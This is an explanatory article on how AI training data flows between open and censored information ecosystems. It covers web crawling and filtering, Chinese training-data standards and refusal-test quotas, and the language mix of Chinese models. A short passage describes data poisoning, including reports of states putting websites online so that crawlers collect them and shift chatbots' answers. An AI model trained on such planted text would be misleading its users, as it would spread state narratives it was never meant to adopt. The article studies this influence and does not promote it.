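# Asymmetric flows of AI training data between open and censored information ecosystems

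## How text becomes training data, and the claim that the flow is unequal

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learns from a large collection of text called its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, and governments differ in what they let people publish there. An information ecosystem is the body of text published in a country or language. In an open ecosystem, the state does not routinely remove or script political content, so a developer who gathers web pages gets both official statements and criticism of them. In a censored ecosystem, the state removes, scripts or deters political content on a large scale, and the developer gets what is left. Developers also train models on text from abroad, as Chinese companies do with American websites and American companies do with Chinese ones.

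*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes training data as flowing both ways between open and censored information ecosystems, with different effects on each. The journal that published it summed up the result as an advantage for autocracies. Most of the evidence on whether that is right comes from China, which combines very extensive censorship with a large AI industry. The answer depends largely on how web pages become training data.

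### From web page to chatbot

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, skips pages that site owners have marked off-limits to crawlers. It prioritizes sites by harmonic centrality, a measure that is higher for sites that many others can reach in few links. A government portal that every ministry and local office links to would probably score well. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and anyone can download it for free. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had used filtered versions of its data.

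Common Crawl's crawler will probably miss a post that a censor deletes the afternoon it appears. If a page is still online when the crawler visits, the copy stays in the archive even if a censor deletes the page later, because Common Crawl does not rewrite its files.

Raw crawls make poor training material, so developers filter them. Few publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. After removing duplicates, the team used one classifier to sort web pages into 24 topics and another to score their quality, then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the test results to predict the best one. The chosen mixture contained a much larger share of science and software than the web does.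 The team also repeated high-quality pages. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of a topic by quality and repeated the top 5% seven times.

None of this is politically motivated, but "Politics" is one of the 24 topics, and its share of the corpus depends on what improves a model's results on tests of skills such as mathematics, code and question answering. Neither classifier labels a page by who wrote it or under what pressure.

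Language filters are blunter because they exclude text regardless of its content. For its model *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the Chinese online retailer JD.com kept only web pages that a classifier confidently identified as English or Chinese. The Olmo team kept only the English documents among its academic PDFs. Filters like these prevent a model from learning anything from Turkmen or Uyghur pages.

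The resulting corpus is still mostly web text. *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper that reuses the Olmo 3 corpus, reports that 76% of its weight goes to general Common Crawl pages and 0.04% to Wikipedia. Small sources can make up a larger share later, however. Question-and-answer material made from Wikipedia accounts for 3% of the shorter training stage that follows.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the quantity

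−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If eight in ten passages continue a sentence about a president with praise, the lowest score goes to a model that gives praise a probability of about 0.8. The formula has no term for truth. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion, much of it text that other models had written, Google's Gemini among them. Training one model on the outputs of another is distillation, and it gives text a second route across borders.

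Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, train it to prefer the better of two responses, and reward it for answers that pass a check. This takes much less data than pretraining. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), for example, fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 2.15 million examples. Yet this is usually the stage where developers teach a model what to decline. If a chatbot will not discuss a massacre, its training data may have contained nothing about it, or may have covered it at length before post-training taught the model to refuse. A user cannot tell which from the refusal alone. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which searches for documents and gives them to the model when it answers. Those documents can shape a reply even if they were never in the training corpus.

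### Removal, flooding and self-censorship

Researchers now tend to use a wider term than "censorship", which in everyday use means deletion. Talgatova (2026) defines information control as restricting access to information and producing, curating and steering it, through state agencies, platforms and proxies. An older scheme from Roberts's 2018 book, which *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) summarises, divides the methods into fear, friction (anything that makes information harder to reach) and flooding. That scheme describes effects on readers. Training data needs a slightly different division, because some friction doesn't change what the corpus contains. For example, China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, limits what people in China can read, but it does not delete a foreign page from an archive in Virginia.

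Removal deletes text or stops its publication, leaving only a gap in the corpus. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, describes how censors delete posts, ban accounts and prevent reporting on certain topics. Less sophisticated governments cut internet access during unrest.

Flooding adds text, including state-coordinated media. This is text that a state scripts or curates for publication, including any copies people later make of it. Yang also points to bots and to paid "astroturfers", who repeat official talking points while posing as ordinary users and whose posts are hard to tell from free discussion.

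People who fear punishment censor themselves, either by staying silent or by writing in code. A crawler can sometimes collect a post before a censor deletes it, but it cannot collect a post that nobody wrote. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes the homophones, puns and euphemisms that Chinese internet users write. Coded posts do reach the corpus, but a model may fail to connect them with their real subject.

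Because a model learns proportions, removal and flooding can have the same effect but take very different amounts of work. In an invented example, 100 pages discuss a leader, 60 critically and 40 favourably. If censors delete 50 of the critical pages, the favourable share rises from 40% to 80%. To reach 80% by flooding alone, the state would have to publish 200 more favourable pages. That used to be a lot of work, but Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese political communication, told Truex in a 2026 interview, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that AI is bringing the cost of producing information down to zero.

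Removing duplicates reduces flooding by exact copies, but near-copies can remain. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* pipeline treats two documents as duplicates when the overlap between their sets of seven-unit sequences reaches 0.9. If the units are words, four scattered one-word changes in a 500-word article lower the overlap to about 0.89, so both versions can stay. The filter would therefore not remove a local newspaper's lightly edited version of a script from the capital.

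### Yang and Roberts's argument

Set out in steps, with numbering that is not their own, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Open text is free for censored states to take.* A government can forbid its citizens to read a foreign website and still let its companies train on the contents.
2. *Their own text is filtered.* By the time anyone collects it, censorship and propaganda have made it more uniform.
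3. *The filtered text enters foreign corpora anyway.* A model that is to write good Chinese needs Chinese text, and by Yang's figures more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China.
4. *Open text also improves tools of repression.* Censorship software has to learn what dissent looks like. A state that has silenced dissent at home has few examples, while foreign platforms are full of them.
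5. *So autocracies gain.* They collect valuable data from democracies, and democracies take in data that repression has damaged.

The Journal of Democracy states the last step flatly in its summary of the essay: "autocracies have the advantage". Yang and Roberts are more careful in their abstract, where they describe a "dual effect" of the two-way flow and call for research into it.

The strong version does not follow from the first four steps alone. Free access to open text gives nobody an edge by itself, since a developer in California can download the same archive. Damaged Chinese text is a problem for American developers, but Chinese developers train on much the same text, unless the platforms or the state let them use what the censors deleted. So if autocracies gain, they must gain in some more specific way. There are at least three possibilities, and each needs its own evidence. Their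 developers might build more capable models, their security services might get better software, or foreign chatbots might describe their governments more favorably, which would benefit even a state with no AI industry.

The meaning of "authoritarian data problem" has changed. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later conference paper by Yang, uses the phrase for a weakness of autocracies. People under repression hide what they think, so the state's data contain less useful information. Law also uses the phrase in this narrower sense. The two meanings are compatible, because a shortage at home would make foreign text worth taking. How much foreign text relieves the shortage is in dispute. The abstract of Yang's experiment on censorship software, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), concludes that the free world can help AI to censor. Law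 thinks the help is limited, because coded speech on Weibo, a Chinese social network, may look nothing like a post on X.

### Three rival views

Many observers expected the opposite result. Stephen Roach, an economist who taught at Yale, argued in Project Syndicate in May 2023 that China had long counted on abundant data and weak privacy protection to win at AI, but that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which left the leadership with a dilemma. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) makes a related case against the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that centralised data might become a decisive strength of autocracies. The post argues that officials whose careers depend on a number will manipulate it, and that machine learning trained on bad data gives bad results.

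That seems a fair point about data on the country itself, such as local statistics or public opinion. It applies less to a language model whose training data on chemistry and programming comes largely from abroad. Anyone who holds the handicap view therefore needs to specify which ability suffers.

Others think open text will subvert censorship, because a model that learns from foreign websites also picks up foreign accounts of Chinese history. Yang reports that China banned ChatGPT for fear that it would open a back door in the Great Firewall, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headlined "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". Roberts, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, takes neither side. She told Truex that people had made similar predictions about social media, which citizens then used to organise and governments used to repress, and she expects much the same of AI. The subversion view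 also assumes that post-training fails to suppress what a model learned in pretraining.

A third objection is that the tilt is towards the West. Yang grants that models trained mainly on English sources tend to reflect popular opinion in Western democracies. From Beijing's point of view, a developer who takes free English text also gets American assumptions, so the supposed advantage looks less like one. This objection is compatible with everything in the numbered list because it concerns a different quantity.

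### Reach, filtering and views

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three asymmetries as one. They concern who can obtain the text, who filters material out (before publication or in the developer's own pipeline), and whose views end up in the finished model.

Reach and filtering can suggest opposite conclusions about the same company. JD.com's developers processed Common Crawl data up to October 2025, so they had the same reach as anyone else. They then ran a classifier to remove what *JoyAI-LLM Flash* calls "policy-prohibited data". The paper does not spell out the policy, which might cover pornography and violence as well as politics. The company's reach suggests no obstacle, but its filtering may be a handicap, and neither shows what the model tells users about Taiwan.

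The argument's first step, that open text is free to take, holds for much of the web but less well for professional journalism. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that state-owned news outlets often have no paywalls because they have not faced the financial pressure that has weakened the press in democracies. Major independent newspapers are also suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. Some of the best reporting in open ecosystems may therefore be harder to collect than a state news agency's output.

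Data poisoning means deliberately planting text to change a model. Waight and colleagues describe the influence of state media as working in a similar way but without requiring intent, so that a script written for newspaper readers in Hunan can affect a chatbot its author never had in mind. States may also come to do this deliberately. Roberts told Truex that Russia was already putting websites online so that Common Crawl would pick them up, which counts as poisoning if that was the purpose.

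Mass surveillance gives a state a different kind of data advantage, though Roach's description of China's old assumption comes close to it. A state with cameras on every street and few privacy rules can collect data on faces, movements and payments in quantities that a democracy would not allow. These records help with facial recognition but are of little use for training a model to summarise a contract. Foreign developers cannot download them from the web, so they are not part of the exchange of published text.

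English would dominate many corpora even without government censorship. Its measured share of the web depends on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* counts pages across the whole web and gets about 20% for English and 19% for Chinese. For the million most visited sites, it estimates the Chinese share at under 3%. When a language has little text online, a model can use it clumsily and rely on foreign sources, as happens with Icelandic, whose speakers have a free press. Scarcity becomes a censorship problem when a state controls much of the text available in a language.

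### Two test cases

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model mostly on English text. The company can get the text, and Chinese censors could not silence the people who wrote it. Filtering comes later, through the company's classifier and post-training, so the model will probably express a mix of views. Its answers about marriage or retirement could well resemble the English-language internet, since the authorities may have no line to enforce on those subjects. But it may refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989, even if its pretraining data included dozens of accurate accounts.

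A refusal of this sort does not show that the model lacks the facts, or that the Chinese web has damaged it in the way the second step of the argument would predict. Comparing the model before and after post-training is a better test, and outsiders can do this with JD.com's model because the company released both versions. If the earlier version answers and the later one declines, the cause is something the company did after pretraining. The share of English in the training data is enough to explain a Western tilt in the answers on marriage, without a political explanation.

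An American model asked about Turkmenistan in Turkmen presents almost the reverse case. Dragomir (2025), in *Turkmen TV*, describes independent journalism in the country as non-existent and state television as a vehicle for glorifying the president and his father. State Media Monitor's *Turkmen State Publishing Service* describes a state-controlled system whose catalogue has 27 categories of newspaper and 28 of magazine, in a country that ranks 173rd of 180 for press freedom in 2026. The Turkmen state, not the American developer, did this filtering, before any crawler collected the text. Unless exiles or foreign broadcasters supply other text, the model's Turkmen will come largely from official prose.

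In this case, the views a chatbot expresses can tilt towards an autocracy even if the American company censors nothing, nobody in Ashgabat has considered chatbots, and Turkmenistan has no AI industry that takes open text in return. The tilt depends only on the second and third steps of the argument, and the possible gain is a flattering answer.

A model with little Turkmen text to learn from might flatter the government because it falls back on bland politeness. *Cross-National Audit*, the online companion to the work of Waight and colleagues, describes one way to separate the effect of scarce text from that of censorship. For each of 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language, the researchers ask a model roughly 135 political questions in both English and that language. Other models then judge which answer reflects better on the leader or institution concerned.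 If scarcity alone were responsible, answers in Icelandic should favour the government as much as answers in a comparably scarce language from a country with censorship. English is an imperfect baseline, though, because the Turkmen state also publishes an English-language newspaper, *Neutral Turkmenistan*, which a crawler can collect.

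## What Chinese rules keep out of training data

Chinese developers can download the same foreign web pages as anyone else, but Chinese rules limit what they may train on. The rules cover companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China. The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Developers may use foreign text in bulk, provided they remove certain documents, including those that criticize the Chinese state. If the rules kept out all foreign text, much of the supposed advantage of autocracies would disappear.

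### The Interim Measures and the standards beneath them

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Chatbots and other services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have to register. According to *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, a company registering a language model must document where its training data came from, show that the data are legal, describe how it filtered out harmful content and report the ratio of domestic to international data.

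The thresholds came from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from February of that year, set out what a company must check before it registers. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued two national standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers the whole service, from data to user complaints. GB/T 45652, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers training data in more detail.

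The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one. But a company that needs to register has a strong reason to follow it, because its stated purpose includes supporting registration and testing. Some of the companies it governs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, helped draft it alongside the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' involvement may be why several of the thresholds look achievable.

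### Which documents count

Both standards use the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information", and both define it mainly through 29 risks listed in an appendix to GB/T 45654. Eight of them come under violations of "socialist core values":

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
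- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

The other 21 are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy. Developers in democracies filter for some of the same things.

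The political items are few but very broad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the data standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). CSET notes in its introduction that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and anything that shows China in an unflattering light. The list makes no exception for true statements, so an accurate report on a mining disaster could count as harming the national image.

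### The 5% test

Under the Chinese standard GB/T 45654, a developer samples each source before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the first sample is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect data from that source. If more than 5% of the second sample is, the developer may not train on the collected data.

In a hypothetical case, a developer samples 10,000 documents from a website. If its reviewers flag 600, or 6%, the developer has to give up the whole site, including the 94% they did not flag. If they flag 400, or 4%, the developer can use the site. The standard sets no minimum sample size, and the result from a small sample depends partly on chance. A site with a true rate of 4% would fail about one time in five if the developer sampled only 100 documents.

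Suppose a foreign newspaper has published 10,000 articles, 300 of them about China, and the reviewers flag 200 of those 300 and nothing else. The rate is 2%, so the newspaper passes. It would pass even if they flagged all 300. A general newspaper can pass however hostile its coverage of Beijing is, as long as that coverage is a small share of what it publishes. But if the reviewers flag 4,000 of the 10,000 articles in a Chinese-language magazine run by exiles, the developer also loses the other 6,000, which may include a good deal of memoir, history and literary criticism.

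Infringement of intellectual property is one of the 29 risks, so if the standards are read literally, reviewers would have to flag every article from a newspaper that had not licensed its work. The copyright rule could then exclude more foreign journalism than the political rules do. The standards also forbid developers to collect pages that a site's owner has closed to crawlers.

### What item-level filtering adds

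After a source passes, developers must still filter all their data, using tools such as keyword lists, classifiers and manual spot checks, and remove any illegal or unhealthy information they find. In the newspaper's case, that means deleting the 200 flagged articles and keeping the other 9,800. The 100 remaining articles about China might cover topics such as car exports and pandas. All the newspaper's reporting on chemistry, football and French elections stays, so the model still learns from most of its content, including its sceptical coverage of other governments.

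Real filters are cruder. TC260 called for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks. A keyword would catch an official defence of the 1989 crackdown as readily as an eyewitness account. If developers rely on keywords, filtering should leave a gap on the subject rather than a one-sided record. A classifier that recognises criticism would skew the remaining data more towards official accounts.

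GB/T 45652 also requires developers to build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language they use. Leaving out a small language may be cheaper than building these for it. JD.com left small languages out, although nothing suggests that this rule was the reason.

GB/T 45654 lets a developer treat a domain name, a data provider or an open dataset as one source, and this choice can greatly affect how much material is excluded. If the exile magazine is part of a dataset with 190,000 harmless documents, the flagged share falls to 4,000 in 200,000, or 2%, and the dataset passes. Item-level filtering should still remove the 4,000 flagged articles, but the magazine's other 6,000 remain in the training data.

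GB/T 45652 pushes developers towards these larger units, probably by accident. It requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Text in one language counts as a type, so no language can have more than 100 sources. A corpus built from Common Crawl draws on far more than 100 websites, so a developer who wants to comply has to count a whole crawl or dataset as one source, at least for this rule. If the developer does the same for the 5% test, the test will rarely exclude anything.

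The final check on the corpus is also looser than the duty to filter. For text, an assessor reads a sample of at least 4,000 items, and the corpus passes if 96% are clean. A second check runs keywords and classifiers over at least a tenth of the data and requires 98% to be clean. In principle, a corpus of a billion documents could pass the second check with 20 million objectionable ones still in it. It could contain more, because a classifier used in the check will probably miss the same documents as the developer's classifier if the two are similar.

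The human readers are unlikely to see documents on rare subjects. If 10,000 of the billion documents described the Tiananmen killings, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. A company could therefore pass without removing any. Whether they stay in depends on the company's keyword list and how diligently the company applies it.

### Foreign text and blocked text

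GB/T 45654 also provides that, where a developer needs foreign data, "training data from domestic and foreign sources shall be reasonably combined". The Chinese word for "foreign" here means outside the mainland's borders, so it covers newspapers in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Neither GB/T 45654 nor GB/T 45652 sets a numerical ratio. GB/T 45652 calls for a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch, and an assessor checks the training records for it.

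Under the final version of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers that use foreign training data must also use domestic data, but an assessor must accept records that show no foreign data at all. This requirement depends on where text comes from, not its language, so English articles from a Chinese state news agency could serve as the domestic part. CSET wrote in its introduction to the 2023 draft for comment that the rules required providers to add foreign-language content. That was a fair reading of the draft, which asked for more diverse sources in every language, but it fits the final text less well.

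The treatment of blocked information has changed more. The 2023 draft barred developers from training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws, and cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which let the authorities order prohibited material from abroad to be blocked. The February 2024 document kept the ban and extended it to information blocked under policy documents. Read broadly, the ban could have excluded every website blocked by the Great Firewall, including pages on uncontroversial subjects. Neither of the 2025 standards includes the ban.

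| Text | 5% limit on a source | Foreign data combined with domestic | Blocked information barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, draft of October 2023 | Yes, with a blacklist | Yes | Yes |
| TC260, February 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAMR and SAC, draft of GB/T 45652, March 2024 | No | No | No |
| SAMR and SAC, GB/T 45654, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAMR and SAC, GB/T 45652, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

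The issuers gave no reason for dropping the ban, and its effect is limited. Content that Chinese law prohibits is still on the list of risks, and the standards do not repeal any law. But a harmless page no longer violates the standards merely because the Great Firewall blocks its site. That supports the first step of Yang and Roberts's argument, that open text is free for censored states to take. Other rules became stricter, as the final version of GB/T 45652 added the 5% limit and the rule on combining sources, which were not in the draft.

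More recently, the CAC has also tried to prescribe what training data should include. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports draft rules from December 2025 for AI services that imitate human companionship. Under the draft, providers should use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture.

### Rules on what the model says

Separate requirements apply to a model's answers, whatever data it was trained on. Under GB/T 45654, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks in the appendix (the 29 above, plus inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services). It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

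The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the model must decline at least 95% of a sample from it. The second must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, and the model may decline no more than 5% of a sample from it. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China. These thresholds don't show how often Chinese models refuse questions in practice.

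These tests reduce the pressure to clean the corpus. GB/T 45654 suggests further training on examples that human annotators have labelled for safety, which could teach a model acceptable answers about 1989 whatever its corpus contained. The regulator can also check a chatbot's answers much more easily than its corpus, since anyone with a phone can question the chatbot but examining the corpus requires access to the company's servers.

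Some Chinese scholars want to shift more of the regulatory burden from training data to model outputs. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Lin (2025) writes that China's training data are too few, too poor in quality and too scattered, partly because of regulation. He recommends lenient rules for training data and strict rules for outputs.

### Enforcement and compliance

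Registration is the routine form of control. China Daily (2025) reported 538 registered generative AI services by the end of August 2025, 192 more than in March. The companies do much of the checking themselves. Under the 2024 document, a company could carry out its own safety assessment or hire someone to do it. At least three responsible people, including the legal representative, had to sign an in-house report. A company could also report that it had failed a requirement if it explained why and described what it planned to do.

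The CAC also runs yearly "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns, which Jernite and colleagues trace back to 2016, with targets ranging from pornography to "historical nihilism", the official term for questioning approved accounts of the past. By deleting posts, these campaigns also change training data without acting directly on AI developers.

In April 2025 the CAC launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Wininger (2025), in *China Launches Special Campaign*, reports that the first phase was to strengthen "source governance", a phrase that might refer to inspecting training data. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025) lists more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of illegal information and 3,700 accounts that the authorities removed, mostly in a drive against face-swapping, voice cloning and unlabelled AI content.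 Its only mention of anything close to training data is that Alibaba's Tongyi platform had enhanced its "data governance".

A four-month campaign in 2026 was to examine whether large models had registered and how their safety reviews worked, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In September the regulator announced that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the best-known Chinese chatbots, were strictly reviewing the content of their raw corpora. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), which carried the announcement, gives no figures for how much text the companies rejected. It describes seven groups of offenders, including accounts that faked disaster footage and apps whose chatbots produced pornography, but none of the listed offenses concerned training data.

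There is some direct evidence that companies skip steps. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that several generative AI platforms in Shanghai had not carried out mandatory security assessments, and that some had to suspend their services pending review. Here too, the problems that came to light were in the output, including pornography, violence and money laundering. Regulators in Beijing have asked companies to strengthen their evaluation of training data, which suggests they are not satisfied with it.

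In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), its English translation of GB/T 45654, CSET says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. This doubt seems well founded for the source-by-source test, which takes time, excludes good text and is very hard for outsiders to verify. It is weaker for item-level filtering, since developers already run classifiers over their data for quality and can easily add another. JD.com added one, though how much political text it removes is unknown.

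## What Chinese developers take from the open web and from foreign models

Chinese rules let developers train on foreign text in bulk, and the best-documented Chinese corpus consists mostly of it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, publicly released that corpus, CCI4.0-M2, in 2025 for pretraining models in Chinese and English. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* puts the main part of the corpus at 85% English and 15% Chinese. The companies behind the best-known Chinese models disclose much less about their data. Some of them also train on text generated by American models, which American companies and security agencies spent much of 2026 trying to stop.

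### A corpus that is 85% English

Most of the English text comes from one dataset, Nemotron-CC, which the American chip company Nvidia made from Common Crawl. It makes up 22.5 of the roughly 30 terabytes in the main part of CCI4.0-M2. Chinese web pages make up 5.2 terabytes, and the rest is mainly code, mathematics, books, encyclopedias and academic papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *CCI4.0* that they chose Nemotron-CC because it did well in comparisons and was much larger than the alternatives.

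The Chinese web text comes from more than ten existing datasets. Fourteen Chinese companies and laboratories, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, supplied Chinese data. The team also extracted Chinese pages from multilingual collections, then converted all the text to Simplified characters, the mainland standard. That suggests some pages were in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so part of the Chinese share is probably foreign as well.

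Liu and colleagues describe a sensitive-word filter only for the Chinese part of the corpus. It removes segments containing "inappropriate vocabulary", partly to comply with what they call usage norms. The English pages went through quality scoring and toxicity checks. If they had no political filter, the corpus could contain English accounts of events that its Chinese pages leave out. A company that trained a public chatbot on it would still have to filter the English text under the standards that took effect in November 2025.

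Another step removes the 0.5% of documents in each subject area that are hardest for a language model to predict. This is meant to discard garbled text, but it might also remove some of the coded posts people write to get past censors.

CCI4.0-M2 shows what a Chinese institute considers a good mixture, but not what any company uses, because a company that supplied Chinese text may never have trained on the finished corpus.

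### What the large developers disclose

According to *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026), technical reports from the large developers, including Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5, give no detailed statistics on training data. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) names Qwen2, GLM and DeepSeek as prominent Chinese models and states that most such models rely on proprietary data. Outsiders therefore cannot check which websites the text came from, how much the companies removed or how much of it other models generated.

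Takase and Honda indirectly estimated the share of each language in the models' training data. They prompted each model with only the marker that opens a text, had it generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, and used a classifier to identify the language of each passage. They assume that a model prompted this way produces each language in about the same proportion as in its training data.

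| Text or model | English | Chinese | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 22.0% |

By this estimate, Qwen 3's training data had about the same share of English as that of Google's Gemma 3, and more than five times the share of Chinese found in Common Crawl. Alibaba seems to have raised the shares of both languages at the expense of all the others.

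The percentages are rough. Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose developer published its language shares, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rank correlation measures only how well the order of the languages matches, so the individual shares could still be far from the true values. They used small Qwen models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the classifier may have counted computer code as English. The study did not cover DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi, whose mixtures could be quite different.

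Another of their experiments gives the Qwen estimate some support. They gave models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and prompted them to reason in a specified language. A larger Qwen 2.5 model averaged 78.1% when reasoning in Chinese and 74.8% in English. Llama 3.1 did much worse in Chinese, scoring 54.9% against 66.2% in English. Qwen 2.5 evidently learned from a lot of Chinese text, even if most of its corpus was English.

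Liu Liehong, the head of China's national data agency, has given very different figures. He said that Chinese data makes up more than 60% of the training data for most Chinese models, and up to 80% for some, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). This might be compatible with the other evidence. "Most models" counts a hospital chatbot the same as Qwen, and China had 538 registered services that month. A small company that fine-tunes Qwen on Chinese documents might also report only the documents it added. Liu had a reason to stress Chinese data, since he was presenting progress in building datasets. For the largest general models, BAAI's published mixture and the text that Qwen generates are better evidence than the round figures Liu gave at a press conference.

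English text can also come from China, since Chinese state media publish in English and Chinese models can generate English training text. BAAI's release includes about 400 billion tokens of reasoning examples that a Qwen model made from existing documents. The amount of such text is probably small compared with the 22.5 terabytes of Nemotron-CC.

### Why Chinese text is scarce

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese vary widely. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) cites W3Techs's figure of 1.3%, compared with nearly half for English. HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, an opinion essay, puts the Chinese share of Common Crawl at 5.2%, slightly above the 4.1% in Takase and Honda's sample. They counted only documents of more than 1,000 characters, which probably excluded more Chinese pages than English ones because Chinese text uses fewer characters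 to say the same thing. If OBDILCI is right that 19% of all web pages are in Chinese, the shortage of Chinese text in crawled data is partly due to crawlers missing Chinese pages.

The number of Chinese speakers cannot explain the language's low share. Japan has less than a tenth of China's population, yet Japanese accounts for about 5% of websites and 4.2% of the Common Crawl sample. Much of the difference must come from how people publish in China, and censorship is only one possible cause.

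Deletion and self-censorship reduce the supply of political text, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis of censorship software (2026). Older pages also disappear. Ian Johnson, who wrote a book about underground historians in China, says in The Star's *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'* (2024) that he cited Internet Archive copies because he knew the Chinese originals would eventually disappear. Some Chinese text therefore survives only in foreign archives, where developers from any country may be able to get it.

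The state also withholds its own records. According to the HotAir essay, China's Supreme People's Court put 23 million rulings online in 2020 and only 3 million in 2023. Courts may have privacy reasons for some of this 87% drop, but it removes a large supply of formal argument in Chinese. Lin lists unreleased public data, regulation and the commercial environment as three constraints on the supply of training data.

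The commercial constraint may be the largest. Much of Chinese online life takes place in apps such as Tencent's WeChat and ByteDance's Douyin. The HotAir essay attributes these companies' reluctance to share data with other developers to concerns about intellectual property and competition. Book publishers have started to resist too. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning in a new translation that forbids anyone to train AI on it. American platforms and publishers impose similar restrictions without any pressure from censors.

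| Missing text | Main cause | Who may still have it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted posts and closed sites | Censorship | The platforms and foreign archives |
| Posts that people did not dare to write | Censorship | Nobody |
| Court rulings kept offline | State secrecy, possibly privacy | The courts |
| Posts on WeChat and Douyin | Competition between companies | Tencent and ByteDance |
| Books closed to AI training | Copyright | The publishers and anyone who buys a copy |

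The causes can overlap, since someone might choose a private WeChat group over a public blog partly because a public post is more likely to cause trouble. The number of websites in China fell by about a quarter between 2017 and 2023, from 5.3 million to 3.9 million, but these figures do not separate sites the authorities closed from sites that shops replaced with a WeChat account.

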